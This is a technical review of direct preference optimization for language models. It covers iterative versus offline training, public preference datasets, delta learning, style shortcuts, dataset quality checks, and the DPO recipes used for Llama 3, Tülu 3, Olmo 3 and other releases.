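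The single-round results of Tu and colleagues suggest that DPO mostly helped the model give answers it could already find. Training on pairs chosen only by whether the answer was correct raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 from 64.2% to 74.2%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. If the model never solves a problem, there is no correct response to put in a pair, so more rounds don't help.

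When the responses to a prompt are nearly identical, the prompt yields either no pair or a pair with a high risk of likelihood displacement. To address this, Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature during the six-round experiment. They used 0.7 for the first three rounds, then 1.0 for two rounds once accuracy had almost stopped rising, and 1.2 for the last. They report further gains after the increases, but did not run the experiment at a constant temperature for comparison.

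### Wrong labels and a merged reference model

*TPMM-DPO* tests a remedy for errors that build up when each policy becomes the next reference model. It averages the weights of all the policies so far, including the SFT model, and uses the merged model as the reference. It sets each policy's share in the average by fitting preference pairs, with a penalty for relying too heavily on a single policy.

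In this experiment, Llama-3.2-3B went through three rounds of training. In each round, a reward model labelled new responses to Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, and a set share of the labels was then flipped at random. GPT-4.1-nano, a small AI judge, compared the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model. The table gives win rates in percent. The first round is the same for both methods because there is nothing to merge yet.

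| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2, ordinary | Round 3, ordinary | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |

With only 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary iterative DPO did worse after the third round than after the second. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback prompts, which the model hadn't trained on, where the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. In a separate length-controlled comparison with GPT-4.1-nano's own answers, the win rate fell from 28.7% to 23.4%, so longer answers may have hidden part of the decline in the main results.

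Merging prevented the reversal when 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped, but did almost nothing at 50%, where the labels carry no information. It also gained 6.9 points in the third round with no labels flipped, so it must do more than protect against random errors. It may help by keeping the reference closer to the SFT model. Iterative DPO with the SFT model as a permanent reference would be a simpler way to do this, but the experiment didn't include it. The learned proportions also mattered, since a plain average reached only 63.7% in the third round with 10% of labels flipped.

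Zhang, Zhou and Cai found no such reversal with 30% of the labels flipped. Their iterative runs averaged 40.9% after the first round, 44.2% after the second and 54.4% after the third. They flipped the labels used to train the preference model, not the labels it later produced. A preference model trained on many pairs can average out random errors, whereas flips made after labelling go straight into the DPO training data. With 45% of the labels flipped, the preference model could no longer average out the errors.

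### What the rounds cost

The number of labels varies widely between experiments. By step 4,000, Guo and colleagues had used about a million AI judgments to label half a million pairs, because the judge read each pair in both orders. At one cent per judgment, that would cost about $10,000. Yuan and colleagues used roughly 60,000 scores to produce 3,964 pairs and 180,000 to produce the next 6,942, but all of these scores came from the model itself.

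Sampling can take longer than training. In Tu and colleagues' six-round experiment on four A800 GPUs, sampling responses took 2 to 2.5 hours per round and training took one hour. The whole run took less than a day, or about three days on one GPU. One of the reinforcement learning projects with similar accuracy used 32 faster H100 GPUs for a day and a half, which is more than ten times as many GPU-hours. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for sampling, more than most small teams can get.

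### Getting iterative gains from offline data

Because of these costs, Zhang, Zhou and Cai designed DP3O to get the benefits of iterative DPO without sampling. It uses a preference model's estimates to soften the labels of a fixed dataset. The preference model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, but it could still help if it learns from those pairs more easily than a policy does.

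One of their experiments supports this explanation. A preference model has to turn each response into one score, while a policy's preference depends on the probabilities it assigns to every token. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the wrong labels but the preference model couldn't.

On win rate against the SFT model, the rounds of iterative DPO compared with the two offline methods as follows:

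| Method | Win rate against SFT model | Win rate against dataset's chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 45.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Offline DPO | 78.6 | 47.9 |
| DP3O | 82.7 | 53.2 |

Iterative DPO needed all three rounds to outperform offline DPO, partly because each round used only a third of the prompts. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which is fair when both are compared with the SFT model. But iterative DPO was almost 8 points ahead when both were compared with the dataset's chosen responses.

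They also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback. With DP3O instead of ordinary DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, DP3O came close to iterative DPO in about half the time. A developer with a good fixed dataset and little computing power can therefore get part of the gain from iterative DPO by training a preference model first. If the developer later samples new responses, the same preference model can label them.

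## Tests of public datasets and of pairs written by other models

A developer who can't afford to sample and label new responses has to choose a ready-made dataset. *DCRM* (2025) groups the common ones by who wrote the responses and how the preference was assigned:

- One model writes both responses and a reward model picks the better one, as in the original DPO recipe.
- Different models or people write the responses and a labeller compares them.
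- Two different models write the responses, and the developer always takes the stronger model's response as the better one.

Most popular public datasets compare responses from different sources. Delta learning pairs a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's, without judging each pair. Researchers disagree about how well it works.

### What the main datasets contain

| Dataset | Prompts | Response writers | Labellers | Pairs | Licence |
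|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' conversations | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers | About 160,000 | MIT |
| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange posts | Forum users | Forum votes | Over 500,000 | CC BY-SA (Stack Exchange), Reddit's API terms (Reddit) |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Users' questions | Many chatbots | The same users | About 34,000 without ties | Apache 2.0 |
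| UltraFeedback | About half requests for information | Four models per prompt | GPT-4 | About 61,000 | MIT |
| HelpSteer | About half requests for information | Language models | Human annotators | About 9,000 | CC BY 4.0 |

HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, according to *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in AIKosh, the Indian government's data catalogue. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit scores, and SHP-2 is a larger version of it. According to SHP's description on the dataset-hosting site DagsHub, a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment and still has a higher score. An earlier comment might have a higher score just because more people saw it.

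For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and also gave it an overall score. It rated all four responses together on the separate qualities, but scored them overall one at a time. *UltraFeedback* (2023) suggests that rating responses together keeps the standard more consistent.

A dataset can have more than one licence. The 2023 release of Chatbot Arena allows commercial use of the prompts but not of the chatbots' answers.

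Most of the newer datasets are larger. The Tülu 3 preference data, often called TuluDPO, has about 271,000 prompts. Its responses come from models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, and GPT-4o judged them. Dolci-Instruct-DPO is about the same size, while the human-labelled HelpSteer3-Preference is much smaller.

### Zephyr

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) showed in *Zephyr* that DPO on public AI-labelled data could produce a good chatbot. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and then ran DPO on the standard pairs from UltraFeedback. The policy generated no responses during training, and a run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

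On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and was trained by Meta on human preferences, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2, Llama 2 Chat 70B had a slightly higher win rate, 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%.

Tunstall and colleagues also compared shorter versions of the training:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
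|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without SFT, the model didn't learn to use the markers that separate conversation turns. Training it to imitate UltraFeedback's best responses lowered its scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the rejected responses must have contributed to DPO's gain. But that gain is clear only on MT-Bench, because on AlpacaEval it was 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2.

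GPT-4 labelled the training data and also judged both tests. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own outputs. They didn't address safety, and they had no on-policy run for comparison. Sun and colleagues later made that comparison using the SFT version of Zephyr.

### Fourteen datasets on one model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of dataset matters by running DPO on Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2, with 14 sets of pairs. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows a selection of the results, and the average covers all six categories.

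| Dataset | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
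| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The best and worst datasets were 9.5 points apart, and some made the model worse than it was without DPO. Dataset size did not predict performance well. HelpSteer did better than SHP-2 with about a fiftieth of the pairs. Factual knowledge stayed within about a point of the SFT model's for almost every dataset.

The low average for Chatbot Arena comes entirely from safety. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The other five categories rose slightly on average, and instruction following improved by 6.5 points. This dataset would seem to be one of the best if judged only by a chat benchmark.

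Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, training PPO's reward model on the same pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, and 1.2 points higher with UltraFeedback. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 2.9 points. In this experiment, the choice of public dataset mattered more than whether the algorithm sampled from the policy.

The datasets differ in prompts, responses, labels and size, so the ranking can't show which of these differences explains it. But Ivison and colleagues also examined subsets of UltraFeedback and concluded that rating separate qualities matters more than having strong models write the responses.

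### Newer comparisons

UltraFeedback is no longer the strongest public choice. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained eight SFT models on each of five datasets with the same training settings and tested them on 14 benchmarks. They then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five. The table gives average scores for four of the models:

| SFT model | Before DPO | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | TuluDPO | UltraMix |
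|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | 34.0 | 33.7 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 36.6 |

TuluDPO was the best of the five original datasets for all eight models. It is more than four times the size of UltraFeedback, which may explain some of its lead. A code-only dataset raised the Llama model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

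To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate the prompts and a reward model score the responses. They kept pairs with good prompts in which the chosen response had the higher score, dropped pairs with low-scoring chosen responses, and removed duplicates. The Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2, barely better than with TuluDPO, because the filtering had removed too many examples of mathematics, code and instruction following. Adding back about 20,000 such pairs raised the average to 56.0, and the dataset was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

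Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mixture after seeing the benchmark results, so some of the gain may be specific to those benchmarks. The six other models also improved, but they were tested on the same benchmarks.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues, whose theorems gave chosen responses the larger role, tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. This is the checkpoint from which the Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 model. They gathered five responses to each prompt from existing datasets and other models, and a reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then fixed one side of the pair and varied the other. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs:

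| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

With UltraFeedback prompts, changing the chosen response moved the win rate by up to 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one by up to 2.9. The effects on other tests were smaller. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% in all UltraFeedback runs.

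A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. When they raised the average reward of the chosen responses by 2.2 and kept the gap nearly constant, the win rate rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. When they kept the chosen responses and widened the gap by 1.6, it rose only from 31.6% to 33.0%. (Keeping the gap constant means that the rejected responses improve too, so the first comparison isn't about chosen responses alone.)

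Continued SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses worked almost as well as DPO on the best and worst responses, with a win rate of 35.8% against 36.5%. The chosen responses were evidently much better than the model's own, and most of the gain could have come from imitating them.

Pan and colleagues also replaced a small share of the offline data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy itself. A 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. A 20% share did no better than 10% in either case. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by about two points with the good data. They didn't try larger shares, so the experiment doesn't show how a fully on-policy dataset would have compared. The results suggest that a developer can gain something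 from on-policy responses without replacing all of a public dataset.

### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same checkpoint and reached a very different conclusion. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they argue that a model can improve by training on responses no better than its own, as long as the chosen response is clearly better than the rejected one.

Their simplest experiment used bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers increased it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers,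 and it went far beyond the heading counts in the data.

For a realistic test, they took the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and replaced all the responses. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling wrote the rejected ones, with no judge. This avoided about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels and cut the computation for generating the data to about 6% of the original. The averages over 11 benchmarks were:

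| Training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

A lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that the weak pairs are better, but matching the original data is impressive. The recipe also matched the original preference data when used to train OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scoring 55.0 against 54.8. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9.

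Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which wrote the chosen responses, scored 57.5 overall, about the same as the SFT model, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the SFT model scored 31.2. Some of the gain could therefore have come from training on responses from a model that was better in particular subjects. That can't explain the improvement in following precise instructions, because Qwen scored 64.0 on that test and the SFT model already scored 71.3 before training on Qwen's pairs raised it to 78.6.

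Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for a simple classifier that learns from two teachers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. The student can improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own errors. Suppose the teachers are at 0.5 and 0.3 and the student is at 0.7, better than both. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.102, so the student improves if $s$ is below about 0.15. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so $s$ is usually close to zero. The limit is lower for better students, about 0.02 for a student at 0.95, so the teachers' errors can cancel the benefit more easily. Training must also stop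 before the student starts to learn those errors.

### Where the two results agree and conflict

Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but only up to about the level of the model being trained.

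Both sets of results could therefore be right if they cover different ranges. Pan and colleagues' lower-ranked responses were probably worse than the SFT model's own, so raising their quality would help under either explanation. The gaps in their pairs may already have been wide enough that widening them added little. But their scores come from a different reward model, so nobody can check this against the 0.55 threshold.

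The measured effect of the chosen responses' quality also depends on the test. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks. In Geng and colleagues' results, using chosen responses from a 3B model instead of a 1.5B model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.8 to 36.1 but the overall average by only 4.1 points. The quality of the chosen responses may matter most for open-ended chat, where style and fullness count.

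The two papers differ on how much the quality of the chosen responses matters. Pan and colleagues expect better chosen responses to keep helping, and expect their quality to limit how good the trained model can get. Geng and colleagues find little further benefit once the chosen responses are as good as the model's own, and in their heading experiment the trained model went far past any such limit. Pan and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out in practice, because a real network generalises to responses outside the data.

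A large gap in model size isn't always enough either. Training on pairs of responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 32B or 14B one made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. The probability of both responses in a pair fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own.

### Style as a shortcut

The most direct challenge to delta learning is from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started from the public preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of a single pair of models, always choosing the larger model's response. The table gives the average change on four benchmarks, in percentage points:

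| Source of the responses | Change |
|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |

The five single pairs lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. In a broader test on six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the original dataset improved all six, while the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B improved three and made three worse.

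Curci and colleagues' explanation is that each model has its own habits of style. If one model always writes the chosen response, its habits predict which response is chosen, whether or not they make the answer better. Suppose a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who guesses the chosen response from that feature alone, and flips a coin when both or neither response has it, is right with probability

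$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

Take a chosen model that uses bullet points 80% of the time and a rejected model that uses them 30% of the time:

- Only the chosen response has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the guess is right.
- Both responses have them in 24% of pairs and neither does in 14%. The coin flip is right in half of these, which is 19% of all pairs.
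- Only the rejected response has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of pairs, and the guess is wrong.

The accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%, as the formula gives. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce it.

DPO can strengthen such a habit until the model almost always follows it. If responses differed only in whether they used bullet points, DPO at β = 1 would multiply the odds of using them by (0.8/0.3)/(0.2/0.7), or about 9.3, according to Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimum. A model that had used them half the time would then use them 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would use them almost always. The 81 headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment are an example of the same effect.

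When many models write the responses and a judge picks between them, a given habit appears sometimes in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, so the differences partly cancel. They have to cancel within each kind of prompt. If the chosen responses use more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in essays, the overall difference can be zero, but the model being trained can still use bullet points to tell chosen from rejected responses in each subject. A judge that likes bullet points would also make them more common in the chosen responses.

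The formula also supports using on-policy pairs. When one model writes both responses, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal before anyone labels the pair, so only the labeller can introduce a link between style and preference.

### How strong the evidence for the shortcut is

Curci and colleagues found large differences in style between chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original dataset. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, but for one pair of these models, a classifier that saw only formatting could still separate chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems, scoring 83% where guessing would score 50%. For another pair of models, it scored 100%. During training, policies learned to rank single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, but they did not improve on the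 benchmarks.

These findings fit the explanation but don't prove that style caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues also drew responses from nine models of different ability, again without a judge. This closed 34% of the gap between the average single pair and the original dataset for one trained model, 39% for a second and 16% for a third, but didn't help the fourth. Most of the original dataset's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the judge's labels.

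The training settings complicate the comparison. Single-pair data often made the models much worse at ordinary learning rates, so Curci and colleagues tried rates as low as 10⁻⁸ for those runs. At that rate a model hardly changes in 1,000 steps, which may be why many of the single-pair results are close to zero.

They also didn't repeat Geng and colleagues' experiment. They used neither Tülu-3-8B-SFT nor the pairing of Qwen 2.5 3B with 1.5B, and OLMo2-1B-SFT is much smaller than the models in the earlier study. Their pairing of Gemma 2 27B with 9B resembles the strong pairs that had already failed in that study, but their pairings with a 0.6B or 1B model don't, and those also did poorly. Until someone runs both recipes on the same models, delta learning looks like an option that takes few resources and sometimes works very well, but needs a trial run first. Olmo 3's developers used it alongside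 judged pairs and found that the two complemented each other.

### Checks before using a public dataset

Training data is sometimes contaminated with test questions. Ivison and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without its TruthfulQA prompts, so their gain in truthfulness can't come from memorised questions. Tunstall and colleagues mention no such removal, so Zephyr's TruthfulQA score may be inflated. A developer can check for contamination by searching the prompts for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmarks, though this misses paraphrased questions.

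**Duplicates.** TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so combining the two repeats many pairs. It also helps to check for pairs with nearly identical responses, which carry little information and can cause likelihood displacement, and for malformed examples such as conversations with empty turns.

**Label errors.** Djuhera and colleagues' reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a fourth general dataset. Some of the disagreements are the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the dataset's, 75% agreement implies that about 14% of the labels are wrong. Reading a sample of the disputed pairs shows whether the label or the reward model is usually wrong. Deleting every disputed pair is risky because the remaining data share the reward model's biases.

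**Likelihood under the SFT model.** DPO already needs the log-probability of every response under the reference model, so this check takes little extra computation. A developer can compare the average log-probability per token of the dataset's responses with that of the SFT model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's responses average −1.5 and the model's own average −0.6, a 200-token response from the dataset has a total log-probability about 180 lower than one from the model, so the model would almost never write anything like it. Training on very unlikely rejected responses risks the squeezing effect. A developer can reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning on the chosen responses first or by replacing some of the rejected responses with the model's own. No study cited here gives a cut-off, so the measure is most useful for comparing one dataset with another.

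**Style differences.** One way to check for these is to train a simple classifier to pick the chosen response from length and formatting alone, then test it on prompts it hasn't seen. Separate runs for mathematics, code and general questions keep opposite style preferences from cancelling out in the total. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring. High accuracy doesn't prove a fault, since a fuller answer can be both longer and better, but comparing pairs of similar length and format can show whether the chosen response is still the better one.

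## Reports and audits of released models

Most experiments change one part of training at a time, but a developer preparing a model for release changes many parts at once and publishes the combination that worked best. The resulting report shows that a recipe can produce a good model at full scale, which few academic experiments can test. Readers can't tell which part of the recipe was responsible unless the developer removed or replaced that part and trained again.

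Scores from before and after each stage are useful, but they can overstate the gains because developers choose their settings partly by looking at those scores. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give a rare measure of this effect in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on two open models from Swiss universities. They used 37 benchmarks to guide development and held out six others. The DPO stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 5.5 points on the development benchmarks and by 2.4 points on the held-out ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5.9 and 0.7 points. Tuning to the development benchmarks probably explains only part of the difference, because the held-out benchmarks don't cover chat, safety or the use of external tools, where DPO helped a great deal.

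A developer's explanation of a result can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues left a final training stage out of their 70B model because the stage seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to mismatched settings in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the stage was stable.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024 with up to 405 billion parameters, went through six rounds of training on new human preferences. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on the preferences collected so far and used it to pick the best of several responses to each prompt. It then ran SFT on data that included these responses, followed by DPO. DPO mostly used the newest human-labelled pairs, whose responses came from the best models of the previous round, so the pairs were close to on-policy.

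Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss and excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly, and attributed this to the conflict.

Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO took less computation on large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta's report doesn't compare training on new preferences with training on the same number of old ones, so the value of the repeated annotation remains unknown.

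Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released the same year, used a single round of DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers. The highest-rated answer became the chosen response and a lower-rated one the rejected response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool as a mix of on-policy and off-policy models, meaning that some responses came from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself.

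The institute tested several of these choices separately. Including the SFT model's own responses gave better results than using only other models' responses. Adding new prompts helped, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Prompts that were new to the model did slightly better than prompts it had already seen in SFT, and the choice of AI judge made little difference. These tests support mixing the SFT model's own responses with those of other models. This approach is much cheaper than Meta's because it needs no human annotators and only one round.

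### Olmo 3 Think

The institute's next major recipe relied much more on other models' responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of model with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, one pass of DPO, and then reinforcement learning.

For the Think models, the researchers used delta learning on 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, with reasoning included in both. The researchers chose this method partly because too few models had openly available reasoning to assemble the varied pool that a judge needs.

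They also tested whether the rejected responses were necessary. Starting from a development version of the 7B model, they ran either more SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs:

| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, writer of the chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
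| Qwen3 0.6B, writer of the rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the score on all ten tests. DPO, which taught the model how those responses differed from worse ones, raised the average score by 2.6 points but lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points.

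Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already imitated. Yet Qwen3 32B did better than the Olmo model on all ten tests, so its average answer was probably not worse than the Olmo model's. But the SFT examples had been selected more strictly. The researchers had run test cases on many of the programming answers, while they filtered the chosen responses only for unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers. The SFT stage also had more than two million examples, so the model may have had little left to learn by imitation.

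This result differs from that of Pan and colleagues, who found that SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses worked almost as well as DPO. Their model had received much weaker SFT beforehand, and they measured chat quality. Imitation seems to stop helping earlier than DPO does, but how early depends on what the model has already learned.

### Olmo 3 Instruct

The Instruct models used a mixture of about 260,000 pairs:

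- About 125,000 delta-learning pairs came from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B without their reasoning.
- About 125,000 judged pairs came from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.
- A further 10,000 pairs covered conversations with several turns. The two responses differed only in the last turn.

The judged pairs did not work at first. Ettinger and colleagues had replaced the judge and the response writers of an older pipeline with stronger ones, and the new data did no better than the old. They suspected that the models in the pool were now all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They therefore made sure that weak models answered every prompt, and then took the worst answer as the rejected response. These are the averages over nine tests for a development version of the 7B model:

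| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and response writers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta-learning and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Making the rejected responses worse improved the result by 2 points, which supports the claim that the difference between responses matters. The evidence that the two kinds of pair complement each other comes mostly from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. That benchmark accounts for more than two thirds of the mixture's average lead over delta learning alone. Without it, the lead would be about 1 point.

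Both kinds of pair favoured long answers. The chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. The researchers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the more concise model performed better after reinforcement learning. Concise answers may have made better use of the 8,000-token limit on each response during reinforcement learning at the 7B size.

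### When to stop

Ettinger and colleagues trained on increasing numbers of delta-learning pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs didn't help or made the model worse. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to fall.

No single stopping point was best for every task, so the researchers tuned the number of pairs alongside the learning rate. The effect agrees with the theory of delta learning, in which a student first gains from the difference between its teachers and later picks up their errors. It also complicates comparisons between datasets. If one dataset has twice as many pairs as another and each run makes a full pass over its data, the run on the larger dataset may go past its best stopping point.

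The effect of the prompt mix was also hard to predict. Adding more programming prompts lowered scores on programming tests. The researchers compared nine hand-made mixtures with a nearly uniform random sample and kept the mixture that scored best.

### Recipes from 2026

Newer developers have placed DPO at different points in training. *Thomson* (2026) describes a recipe with no separate SFT stage. After further pretraining, the model has one DPO stage on a broad range of tasks and a second on long research tasks, with some supervised training added where a task needs it. DPO is meant to give the reinforcement learning that follows a better starting point at lower cost. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) is first trained on a teacher model's outputs, then given one pass of offline DPO with length normalisation. Training then alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT.

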